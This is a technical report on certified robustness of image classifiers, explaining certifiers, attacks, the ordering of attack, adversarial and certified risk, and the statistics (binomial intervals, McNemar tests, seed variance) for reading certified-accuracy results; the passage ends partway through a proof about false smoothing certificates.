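# Certified test accuracy as an estimate of certified risk on new inputs

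## What certified accuracy measures and what it estimates

Certified accuracy measures how well a classifier withstands deliberate small changes to its inputs. It is the fraction of a set of labelled examples that the classifier labels correctly and for which a mathematical proof shows that no change within a stated limit would alter the answer. The measure grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after faint noise is added, although people still see a panda.

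A classifier is a function that takes an input, usually an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most of the classifiers discussed below are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the one with the highest score. The test set consists of labelled examples that the developers kept out of training. CIFAR-10, a common source of these examples, contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in a thousand. The population is the probability distribution that researchers assume generates all labelled inputs, both those in the test set and those the classifier will receive later. Nobody can write down this distribution for photographs, so researchers have to work from a sample.

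The perturbation set of an input contains the input itself and every altered version that the attacker may use. Researchers usually define it by a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a radius, which limits that size. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than the radius. Under the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed the radius, so an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. For example, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, or of 8 levels in each of a thousand (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

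A certificate proves that the classifier returns the same label everywhere in the perturbation set around one input. It does not prove that the label is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model misclassifies an image with high confidence, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby. Certified accuracy therefore counts an input only if its predicted label is both correct and certified.

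The certifier is the procedure that looks for the proof. It is sound if it never certifies an input whose label an allowed perturbation can change. It is complete if, given enough time, it determines for every input whether such a perturbation exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never certifies anything is sound. Completeness can take a lot of computation, because the problem is NP-complete for ordinary neural networks and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Most certifiers that run on large networks are sound but incomplete, so an input they fail to certify may still be robust.

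### How certifiers and attacks work

One family of certifiers bounds the network's margin, which is the score of the predicted label minus the highest score among the other labels. If the margin stays positive over the whole perturbation set, no allowed change can alter the prediction. The exact minimum is hard to find because each artificial neuron applies a kinked function, typically the ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. The certifier therefore encloses each kink between straight lines and works through the layers to compute a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound proves that the prediction cannot change, but a negative one may mean only that the lines were too loose. In that case the certifier uses branch-and-bound search, which *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues,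 2025) explains. It picks a neuron whose input could still be positive or negative and splits the problem into those two cases. The kink disappears in both, which tightens the bounds. The certifier then discards every case with a positive bound and splits the others again. Once it has split every such neuron, it has either a proof or a counterexample, but the number of cases can double with each split, and in practice a time limit often ends the search with the answer "unknown".

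*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach won the field's annual contest in 2026. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. The scoring reflects the weight the field puts on soundness. A tool gets ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

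A second approach builds the guarantee into the network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If L is known for the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is the margin divided by L√2, which takes one ordinary run of the network to compute. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. A standard network has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a far smaller margin, yet its certified radius is about 0.24. However, the designer must control L during training. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid upper bound on L, but for an ordinary network the product is usually huge. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists two CIFAR-10 networks with identical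 layers. The product is 0.99 for the one trained with Lipschitz control and 632 for the other.

Randomized smoothing puts no conditions on the network. It replaces the network with a voting classifier, which adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, has the network classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the network gives a noisy copy the top label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, the vote's result cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Here σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. The certificate covers the voting classifier, not the network inside it. Because the certifier estimates p from samples, the certificate has a small chance of error, at most 0.1% per image in their main experiments. Each certificate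 required 100,000 noisy copies and, on ImageNet, took 110 seconds. In 2019 smoothing was the only certified method that worked on ImageNet; by 2023 Mangal and colleagues could cite Lipschitz networks that also did.

An attack addresses the same question by searching the perturbation set for a point that the classifier gets wrong. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in the set, computes which direction shrinks the margin fastest, takes a step that way, moves back into the set if the step left it, and repeats. Where gradients are missing or useless, an attacker can estimate a direction from the effect of small random changes to the input, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) did in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. A successful attack proves that the classifier isn't robust at that input, but a failed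 one may have missed an error. Early researchers often mistook failed attacks for robustness. One ImageNet defence that kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation fell to 0% under the stronger search in that paper. Evaluators have since moved to standard sets of attacks such as AutoAttack, which combines four, but these can also miss errors.

### Three ways for one input to fail

Take an input x with correct label y, a classifier, an attack and a certifier. Three indicators record failure, each equal to 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

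- a = 1 if the classifier mislabels x as it stands or after the attack has altered it;
- b = 1 if the classifier mislabels at least one point in the perturbation set of x;
- c = 1 if the classifier mislabels x or the certifier returns no certificate for it.

If a = 1, then the unaltered input or the attack's output is a mislabelled point in the perturbation set, so b = 1 as well. This step needs the attack to respect the limit. Now suppose c = 0. The classifier labels x correctly and a sound certifier has proved that the label is constant over the set, so every point in the set gets the correct label and b = 0. Turned round, b = 1 forces c = 1. Hence for every single input

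a ≤ b ≤ c.

Averaging preserves the order. Over the population, the average of a is the attack risk, the average of b the adversarial risk and the average of c the certified risk, so

attack risk ≤ adversarial risk ≤ certified risk.

The same chain of inequalities holds for averages over any finite list of inputs. We call those averages rates and use the word risk only for the population. Certified accuracy is one minus the certified rate on the test set. The right-hand inequality becomes an equality if the certifier is complete and has unlimited time, because b and c then coincide, but it can fail if the certifier is unsound.

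Uesato and colleagues define adversarial risk more generally, as the expected worst loss in a neighbourhood of a random input, and treat the risk under a particular attack as a surrogate that underestimates it. Their neighbourhood contains only points that could come from the population. Certifiers instead cover every point within the radius, including images that no camera would produce, and the definition of b uses this stricter convention.

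### A fixed list and a population

Cohen and colleagues reported 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on a subsample of 500 ImageNet images. Someone who quotes that number could mean the share of those 500 images that the model classified correctly and certified at that radius, or an estimate of the same share for new images from the same distribution.

A certified accuracy of 49% on 500 test images at radius 0.5 can be read in two ways. It can mean that for about 245 of these images, the classifier is right and no perturbation below 0.5 changes its answer. Apart from the small error probability that comes with smoothing, this is true however the images were chosen, but it implies nothing about any other image. The figure can also be read as an estimate that the next image has roughly a 49% chance of being correctly labelled and certified. This estimate depends on the 500 images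 being random draws from the same population as the next one, an assumption that the proofs do not supply.

Mangal and colleagues keep the two apart in their notation. They use the term verified robust accuracy, or VRA, for what this report calls certified accuracy, and define an empirical version on a data set of n labelled pairs and an expected version on a distribution. In words and symbols, with F the classifier and C(x) = 1 meaning that the certifier returned a certificate:

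empirical VRA = (number of pairs with F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(xᵢ) = 1) / n

expected VRA = probability that F(X) = Y and C(X) = 1 for a random pair (X, Y)

(Their expected version compares F(X) with a true labelling function instead of a random label Y, which is equivalent when every input has one correct label.) The empirical value is one minus the certified rate, and the expected value is one minus the certified risk. If the test inputs are random draws and nobody used them to choose the model or the certifier, the empirical value equals the expected value on average, and standard inequalities limit how much the two are likely to differ.

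Researchers go from claims about the test set to claims about the population partly because they have little choice. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that they care about all relevant inputs, but that this set has no formal description, so they use the test set in its place.

Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the population probability that an input is both correctly labelled and robust, which is one minus the adversarial risk. They describe certified accuracy on a test set as a lower bound on this probability. Certified accuracy is always a lower bound on robust accuracy for the same test set, because every input that is certified and correct is also robust and correct. The expected VRA is likewise a lower bound on the population's robust accuracy. But certified accuracy on a particular test set can exceed the population's robust accuracy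 by chance, even when every certificate is valid.

### Certified risk belongs to a model and a certifier together

The indicator b depends on the classifier and the perturbation set. The indicator c also depends on the certifier, so changing the certifier can change the certified risk without changing the network's weights. Chiu and colleagues ran seven certifiers on one CIFAR-10 network, CNN-A-Adv, at an ℓ2 radius of 32/255. The network correctly labels 70.5% of the unperturbed test images.

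| Certifier | Certified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer Lipschitz constants | 0% | 0.4 s |
| α-CROWN | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
| Original SDP-CROWN | 9% | 8.0 s |
| β-CROWN | 12.5% | 122 s |
| BICCOS | 13.5% | 123 s |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN | 39.5% | 25 s |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN with branch-and-bound | 49% | 49 s |

The certified rate runs from 100% down to 51% for the same network. Under projected gradient descent, the network still classified 63.5% of the images correctly, an attack rate of 36.5%. Even the best certifier in the table therefore leaves 14.5% of the images undecided, meaning neither broken by an attack nor certified.

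The choice of certifier can also reverse a comparison between models. Under the original SDP-CROWN, CNN-A-Adv4 has a higher certified accuracy than its sibling network CNN-A-Adv, 14.5% to 9%. Under the affine-image version with branch-and-bound, its certified accuracy is lower, 42% to 49%. A ranking based on the older figures would have reflected how easy each network was for the original SDP-CROWN to handle.

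Earlier work shows the same rise across successive tools. For CNN-B-Adv, another CIFAR-10 network, tested at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, Zhou and colleagues list certified accuracies of 38%, 47.5%, 49% and 54.5% under four certifiers, with an attack-based upper bound of 65%. Certified accuracy can also depend on the certifier's settings. The branch-and-bound runs in the table stopped after 150 seconds per image, and a longer limit or a faster processor could only have moved images from undecided to decided. A report of certified accuracy is therefore incomplete without the certifier and its time limit.

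### Ten inputs by hand

Suppose a test set has ten inputs and, unrealistically, that the truth about each is known.

| Inputs | Situation | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The classifier mislabels it unaltered | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The attack finds a harmful perturbation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A harmful perturbation exists, but the attack misses it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | No harmful perturbation exists, but the certifier finds no proof | 0 | 0 | 1 |
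| 6 to 10 | Correct and certified | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate | | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Certified accuracy is 50%. An evaluator with only the attack and the certifier would see 20% and 50% but not the 30% between them, because inputs 3, 4 and 5 would all be undecided and the evaluator could not tell them apart.

If the evaluator uses a stronger attack that breaks input 3, the attack rate rises to 30% and the other two rates stay the same. No attack can raise it further, since inputs 4 and 5 have no harmful perturbation. If the evaluator instead keeps the original attack but uses a stronger certifier that certifies input 4 as well as everything the old one did, the certified rate falls to 40%. It could fall to 30% if the certifier also certified input 5, but a sound certifier will never certify input 3. The adversarial rate is 30% throughout because the classifier does not change.

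Drawing ten new inputs can change the measured rates without changing the risks in the population. With the original attack and certifier, the new list might contain one input that the classifier mislabels unaltered, one breakable input that the attack misses, two robust inputs without a proof, and six certified ones. The three rates are now 10%, 20% and 40%, all different from before. The certified rate of 40% matches the one that the stronger certifier produced on the old list, but this time the improvement came from luck rather than new proofs. If the certified risk is 50%, a new set of ten gives exactly five failures only about a quarter of the time, and in about a third of draws certified accuracy is at most 30% or at least 70%.

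## Confidence intervals for certified accuracy

Certified accuracy measured on ten inputs can easily shift by twenty points through chance. Published test sets range from about 100 to 50,000 inputs, and the binomial distribution gives the chance variation to expect at each size.

### Why the count is binomial

Suppose that the developers settle the classifier, the radius and the certifier before anyone looks at the test set, and that the n test inputs are independent draws from the population. Suppose also that the certifier is deterministic, so that it always returns the same answer on the same input. Let q be the expected VRA, which is one minus the certified risk. Each input then has probability q of being correct and certified, whatever happens on the other inputs, and the number K of such inputs has a binomial distribution:

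P(K = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · qᵏ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The certified accuracy K/n equals q on average, and its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)/n). The standard deviation is largest at q = 50%, where it is 2.2 percentage points for 500 inputs and 0.5 percentage points for 10,000. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many inputs.

The confidence interval formula does not include the norm, the network or the proof technique. Each input counts as one success or one failure, so using more computation per certificate does not add statistical precision.

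The formula fails if developers keep whichever model scores best on these inputs, which pushes K upwards, or if the inputs include near-duplicates, such as neighbouring frames of one video, which make K vary more than the formula implies. Later sections cover both problems. A time limit can also make a branch-and-bound certifier succeed on an idle machine and time out on a busy one, so evaluators should keep the load steady. Randomized smoothing is not deterministic, but if the certifier draws fresh noise for every image, the successes are still independent and K is still binomial. The q in the formula then includes the small chance that a certificate is false.

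### Three ways to compute an interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a rule that captures the true q in at least 95% of repeated samples. The 95% describes the rule, because any single interval either contains q or doesn't.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial formula to exclude values of q under which a count at least as extreme as the observed k successes would be too unlikely. The lower limit is the smallest q at which k or more successes have a probability above 2.5%, and the upper limit is the largest q at which k or fewer do. The interval excludes the true q only if the count lands in one of two tails, each with a probability of at most 2.5%, so it misses the true q in at most 5% of samples for every q and n.

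In practice, the interval misses q less than 5% of the time. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, explains that n inputs allow only n + 1 different counts and therefore only n + 1 different intervals, so coverage cannot be exactly 95% at every q. The paper also states that no other deterministic rule with guaranteed coverage gives shorter intervals. Voráček removes the excess coverage by adding a random number to the calculation. This suits counting noisy copies inside a smoothing certifier, but for a published score, two analysts with the same data could report different limits.

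The Wilson interval uses the normal approximation to the binomial. It keeps every q that lies within z standard deviations of the observed share p̂, where z = 1.96 for 95% and the standard deviation is the one that q itself would produce. Solving for q gives the form printed in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026):

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The better-known Wald interval, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), uses the standard deviation at p̂ instead. If the model succeeds on every test input, the interval's width is zero, even though a finite sample cannot show that the model never fails.

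The Hoeffding interval uses the fact that the mean of n independent quantities between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 5% gives a margin of t = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which depends on n but not on the measured accuracy.

Researchers have used simulations to check how often such intervals contain the true value. In the experiments of Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time at n = 100. Wald coverage was also below 95% throughout the simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). Wilson coverage was usually within 2.5 points of the target, with a low of 89% in the extreme case of 11 inputs and a true share of 95%, and Clopper-Pearson coverage almost always exceeded the target.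 Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or a Bayesian interval because Clopper-Pearson is unnecessarily wide. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* describes the extra width as a modest drawback and recommends Agresti-Coull, which is closely related to Wilson.

Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals differ very little at the sample sizes common in certification. The table gives two-sided 95% intervals for two results discussed below and for a perfect score.

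| Successes | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245 of 500 (49%) | 44.5% to 53.5% | 44.6% to 53.4% | 42.9% to 55.1% |
| 6,100 of 10,000 (61%) | 60.0% to 62.0% | 60.0% to 62.0% | 59.6% to 62.4% |
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 99.963% to 100% | 99.962% to 100% | 98.6% to 100% |

Clopper-Pearson is the natural choice when someone will rely on the stated confidence whatever the true value is, as in a safety argument. Wilson works well for error bars on reported results, where having coverage close to the stated level on average matters more than a guarantee. For a plain success count, Hoeffding gives wider intervals than necessary, especially near 0% and 100%. It is useful for deciding how many inputs to certify before p̂ is known. For example, a margin of one percentage point takes about 18,400 inputs by Hoeffding. It also covers averages of scores that aren't simply success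 or failure, for which the binomial formula does not hold.

### Two results from 2019

The 49% in the table is the certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues report on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. With 95% confidence, the share of new ImageNet-like images that their smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies lies between 44.5% and 53.5%. If only a lower bound is needed, the one-sided 95% bound is 45.2%.

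The 61% comes from the same paper and covers all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, at a radius of 0.25 and a noise level of 0.25, so the margin is about one point. A printed 61% could stand for any count from 6,050 to 6,149, so rounding adds as much as half a point of uncertainty, which another decimal place would have removed. Some of the paper's comparisons between noise levels depend on differences of about one point: at radius 0.25, the classifier with noise level 0.12 scored 60%, and at radius 0.5, the classifiers with noise levels 0.25 and 0.50 scored 42% and 43%.

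The ImageNet sample is small because each image took 110 seconds to process. The 500 images took about 15 hours, and the 50,000 images in the usual validation set would have taken the same processor about two months. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that this computing time has limited most evaluations of smoothing to at most 1,000 images. With 1,000 images and a score near 50%, the margin is about three percentage points.

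### Very small risks

When all n inputs succeed, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the certified risk is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. This is the risk R at which the probability of n successes, (1 − R)ⁿ, is 5%. Cohen and colleagues use the same formula in their certifier, where it limits what they can conclude about an image when all of its noisy copies get the same label.

A perfect score on 10,000 inputs is therefore compatible with a certified risk of 0.03%. (The table's limit of 99.963% corresponds to a slightly higher risk, 0.037%, because a two-sided interval allots only 2.5% to each side.) At a risk of 0.03%, a system that handles a million inputs a day would misclassify or fail to certify about 300 of them. Hoeffding's inequality is too loose to be useful here, because its one-sided limit for the same perfect score is 1.2%, about forty times as high.

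To show with 95% confidence that the certified risk is below 0.01%, an evaluator needs to test 29,956 inputs without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 inputs. Even a model with a true certified risk of 0.001%, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one failure among the 29,956 inputs. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so it is too small to support this claim for any model or certifier.

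Image classifiers are far from this regime. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *LipNeXt* is 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, so the other 18.3% of test images are misclassified or have no certificate. The limit matters for narrow tasks on which a network can succeed almost every time.

### One band for all radii

Papers on certification usually plot certified accuracy against the radius. A separate 95% interval at each radius does not give 95% confidence in the whole curve, because the chance that at least one interval misses the true value can exceed 5%.

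We can score each test input by the largest radius at which its prediction is both correct and certified, and give misclassified inputs a score of −1. Certified accuracy at radius r is then the share of inputs that score at least r. Plotted against r, this share is an empirical survival function. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, the probability that it differs from its population counterpart by more than t at one or more radii is at most 2exp(−2nt²), where n is the number of test inputs.

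This is the same expression as in Hoeffding's inequality, so it gives the same margin of 6.1 points for 500 inputs and 1.4 points for 10,000. An evaluator who quotes a Hoeffding margin at one radius can therefore extend it to every radius without widening it.

For example, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues with noise level 1.00 has a certified accuracy of 38% at radius 0.5, 33% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. With 95% confidence, the population values at these radii and all radii in between are simultaneously within 6.1 points of the measured values. The band is widest relative to a single-radius interval at the ends of the curve. At radius 3.0, the band runs from about 6% to 18%, while a Clopper-Pearson interval for that radius alone runs from about 9% to 15%.

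The certifier sometimes bounds the curve more tightly than any sample could. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, a smoothing certifier with noise level 0.25 and an error limit of 0.1% cannot certify a radius above about 0.95. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is therefore zero for the whole population, although the band alone would allow up to 1.4% on CIFAR-10.

The band requires that a certificate at one radius also count at every smaller one. Smoothing and Lipschitz certifiers satisfy this because they return a radius. A branch-and-bound certifier that runs separately at each radius might time out at a small radius and succeed at a larger one. A proof at the larger radius also covers the smaller perturbation set, so the evaluator can record the largest radius certified. The band also applies to only one model. In their headline table, Cohen and colleagues pick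 the best noise level for each radius, such as 0.25 at radius 0.5 and 1.00 at radius 3.0, so a band for one classifier doesn't cover the whole table.

### Comparing two models on the same inputs

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. If the intervals don't overlap, the models almost certainly differ. The standard deviation of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two separate standard deviations, so a gap wider than the two margins combined is significant however the results are related. If the intervals do overlap, the models may still differ, because both were tested on the same inputs. Some images are easy for every network and others are hard, and this shared difficulty moves both scores together and largely cancels out of the gap between them.

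McNemar's test uses only the inputs on which the models disagree. Let u be the number of inputs on which only model A succeeds and v the number on which only model B does. If the two models have the same certified risk, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either model, so u behaves like the number of heads in u + v tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, and a p-value below 5% conventionally counts as significant. For large counts, (u − v)²/(u + v) above 3.84 corresponds to p below 5%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* recommends the test for comparing two classifiers on one test set, provided the cases are independent.

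Suppose model A succeeds on 620 of 1,000 inputs and model B on 600. Their separate intervals are about 59% to 65% and 57% to 63%, which overlap widely. The table shows two ways these totals could arise.

| | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 590 | 410 |
| Only A succeeds | 30 | 210 |
| Only B succeeds | 10 | 190 |
| Neither succeeds | 370 | 190 |
| McNemar's p-value | 0.002 | 0.34 |
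| 95% interval for A minus B | 0.8 to 3.2 points | −1.9 to 5.9 points |

A split of 30 to 10 is strong evidence that A is better, but chance often produces a split of 210 to 190. The two percentages are the same in both columns. The last row uses Bowyer and colleagues' formula for paired samples, which takes the difference between the models' results on each input and treats those differences as a single sample.

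### The margins in LipNeXt's results

*LipNeXt*, a paper from January 2026, presents networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and up to two billion parameters. Hu and colleagues compare them with earlier designs, chiefly BRONet, a Lipschitz network from 2025, and report each result as a percentage without error bars. The next table uses their CIFAR-10 figures for networks trained without synthetic images, on the assumption that these figures cover all 10,000 test images. The last column, calculated from McNemar's formula, gives the largest number of images on which only one of the two networks can succeed if the gap is to be significant at the 5% level.

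| LipNeXt size | Radius | LipNeXt | BRONet | Gap | Significant if they disagree on at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 36/255 | 71.2% | 70.6% | 0.6 | about 940 images |
| 64 million | 72/255 | 59.2% | 57.2% | 2.0 | any possible number |
| 64 million | 108/255 | 45.9% | 42.5% | 3.4 | any possible number |
| 256 million | 36/255 | 73.2% | 70.6% | 2.6 | any possible number |
| 256 million | 72/255 | 58.8% | 57.2% | 1.6 | about 6,700 images |
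| 256 million | 108/255 | 43.3% | 42.5% | 0.8 | about 1,700 images |

Three of the six gaps are too large for the sampling of test images to explain, no matter which images each network succeeded on. The same is very probably true of the 1.6-point gap, because networks trained on the same data normally disagree on fewer images than the roughly 4,900 expected if their successes were independent. The gaps of 0.6 and 0.8 points cannot be judged from percentages alone. The 0.6-point gap, which is 60 images, would be overwhelming evidence if LipNeXt succeeded on 60 images where BRONet failed and the reverse never happened, but negligible evidence if the networks disagreed on 4,000. A record of whether each network succeeded on each image would settle both cases.

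On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues report 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1, against 14.2% for an earlier network, LiResNet. Sampling error could not plausibly explain that gap. At radius 36/255, their largest network reaches 41.2%, while BRONet scores 37.6% without synthetic training images and 40.7% with them. Even with all 50,000 validation images, the half-point gap to the stronger BRONet is smaller than the two margins of error combined, so judging it also requires per-image results.

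Many of the smaller comparisons in the paper are even closer. Among the earlier designs trained with synthetic images, BRO has a certified accuracy of 78.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 and SOC has 78.2%, a difference of ten out of 10,000 test images. This difference would be significant only if the two networks' results differed on no more than about 20 images.

The paper also compares two activation functions, the nonlinear steps between a network's layers. One is MinMax, and the other is a setting of the paper's own function that the paper proves has the same expressive power. MinMax scores 72.7% and the alternative 72.9%, and the paper describes MinMax as slightly worse. MinMax scores lower in all eight columns of the results table. However, the columns come from only two data sets, and the four columns for each data set use the same test images, so they are far from eight independent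 confirmations.

### Rank tests over many data sets

Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, did test their comparisons, but with data sets as the unit instead of inputs. They trained six kinds of Lipschitz network on 121 small classification tasks from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly tabular data, using four-fold cross-validation. For each task they ranked the six designs by certified accuracy, with 1 for the best, and then averaged the ranks. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 the averages were:

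| Design | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Sandwich | 2.02 |
| LDLT-R (theirs) | 2.72 |
| Orthogonal | 3.42 |
| SLL | 3.43 |
| LDLT-L (theirs) | 3.79 |
| AOL | 5.64 |

An Iman-Davenport test rejected the hypothesis that all the designs are equally good, with a p-value around 10⁻¹⁶. For individual pairs, the authors used the Nemenyi test, which counts two designs as different if their average ranks differ by more than 0.685. They also ran Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which rank the differences in certified accuracy on each task by size and compare the ranks favouring one design with those favouring the other. A Holm correction made the significance threshold stricter to allow for the fifteen pairs.

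The paper's LDLT-R beat SLL, its closest relative, on 81 tasks and lost on 39, with a median advantage of 1.2 points and a corrected p-value of 0.00025. It lost to Sandwich on 80 of 121 tasks. Orthogonal and SLL were indistinguishable. At radius 1, the average ranks of Sandwich and LDLT-R differed by 0.64, just under the Nemenyi threshold, but the Wilcoxon test still found a significant difference between them. LDLT-L tied with Sandwich for the best average rank on ordinary accuracy but ranked fifth on certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

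These tests compare designs across tasks in general and give no interval for the certified risk of any one network. A design can do significantly better over 121 tasks and still be worse on a particular one. The tests also treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger population, but researchers picked them. The paper reports average scores such as 52.9% ± 25.3 for LDLT-R at radius 72/255, where the second number is the spread between easy and hard tasks, not the margin of error of the average.

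### Variation between training runs

The binomial intervals and paired tests above apply to networks that are already trained. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, which a program usually generates from a starting number called the seed. A run with a new seed produces a different network, with its own certified risk. The interval for a single network is enough for a company that deploys that network, but a researcher who claims that one training method is better than another has to know how much the results vary from run to run.

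Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much certified robustness varies with the training seed. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran the certifier α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, it proved that the prediction was constant on an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the ten networks, although their ordinary accuracies varied by only 0.06 points.

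Sampling error cannot account for this. With 100 images and a share near 54%, its standard deviation is about 5 points at most. Le and Cao also split the 100 images into halves. The networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.966, so networks that did well on one half did well on the other. The MNIST networks therefore do differ in certified risk, and a larger test set would only measure the differences more precisely.

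Le and Cao's second task was recognising frost in images of the Martian surface. The standard deviation across seeds was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii they list, and 11.8 at the sixth. With 100 images, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points if the networks succeeded independently of each other. The correlation between the two halves of the test set fell as low as 0.31. Le and Cao take this low correlation as a sign that certified robustness generalises poorly on this task. A simpler explanation is that each half had only 50 images, which gives every score a standard error of up to 7 points and hides any real differences. More test images would help on this task.

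Le and Cao compare their largest standard deviations, 28.9 and 11.8 points, with the improvements claimed in eleven papers on certification. Those improvements range from 2.0 to 9.9 points, and none of the papers, which include *LipNeXt* and the one that introduced BRONet, gives a confidence interval. Le and Cao's criticism of the missing intervals is fair, but their comparison of sizes is weaker because the ten MNIST networks had ordinary training, with nothing to control their margins. The average certified accuracy of these networks falls from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. The drop is so steep that a network can score some 30 points higher than another if it is robust to perturbations one seventh larger. Networks trained for certification, which Le and Cao did not test, usually lose certified accuracy more gradually as the radius grows, and their scores may vary much less between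 seeds.

Even modest variation between training runs would matter for the closest published margins. If the certified accuracy of separately trained networks of each design has a standard deviation of s points, the difference between one network of each design has a standard deviation of s√2. A gap of 0.6 points, as between the smaller LipNeXt network and BRONet, would then be significant evidence about the designs only if s were below about 0.2 points. Hu and colleagues report one figure per configuration, so s is unknown. Even if McNemar's test showed that one of these two networks has higher certified accuracy than the other on the population of CIFAR-10 images, a retrained pair might rank in the opposite order.

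This problem affects the rank tests of Juston and colleagues less, because they trained new networks for each task and each fold, so lucky and unlucky runs tend to average out over the 121 tasks. On a single data set, researchers can train several networks per design and average their scores. Averaging ten runs cuts the training variance to a tenth, but the error from sharing one set of test images remains, and only more test images can reduce it.

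## When a certificate itself can be wrong

A randomized smoothing certifier uses a sample of noisy copies of the input to compute a lower confidence limit for the top label's probability. This limit can exceed the true probability by chance. The reported radius is then too large, and the certificate may be false.

For any given image, the probability of a false certificate is at most the error level α, which is 0.1% in the main experiments of Cohen and colleagues. The share of returned certificates that are false can be much higher. Suppose that at some large radius the certifier reports only 1% of images as correct and certified. Each of the other 99% or so can produce a false certificate with probability up to 0.1%, so almost a tenth of the reported certificates could be false. Voráček points out that α, like any confidence level, describes the procedure and not a certificate it has already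 returned.

In practice, false certificates are usually much rarer than α allows. The error rate comes close to α only when the true probability is almost exactly the value the radius requires. An image far below that value almost never receives a false certificate.

### A bound for the tested images

Cohen and colleagues call the share of images that the certifier reports as correct and certified the "approximate" certified accuracy. Theorem 6, in their Appendix D, turns it into a lower bound on the true share. Let m be the number of test images and Y the number reported at radius r. Let zᵢ = 1 if the smoothed classifier really does give the correct label everywhere within r of image i, and 0 otherwise. Then with probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise,

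(1/m) Σ zᵢ ≥ [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α)

The proof has four steps.

1. Call an image good if zᵢ = 1 and bad if zᵢ = 0. The count Y is the number of reported good images plus the number of reported bad ones, although nobody can observe the two parts separately.
2. The certifier can report a bad image only by issuing a false certificate, which has probability at most α. With B bad images, the number of reported bad ones therefore has a mean of at most αB and a variance of at most α(1 − α)B.
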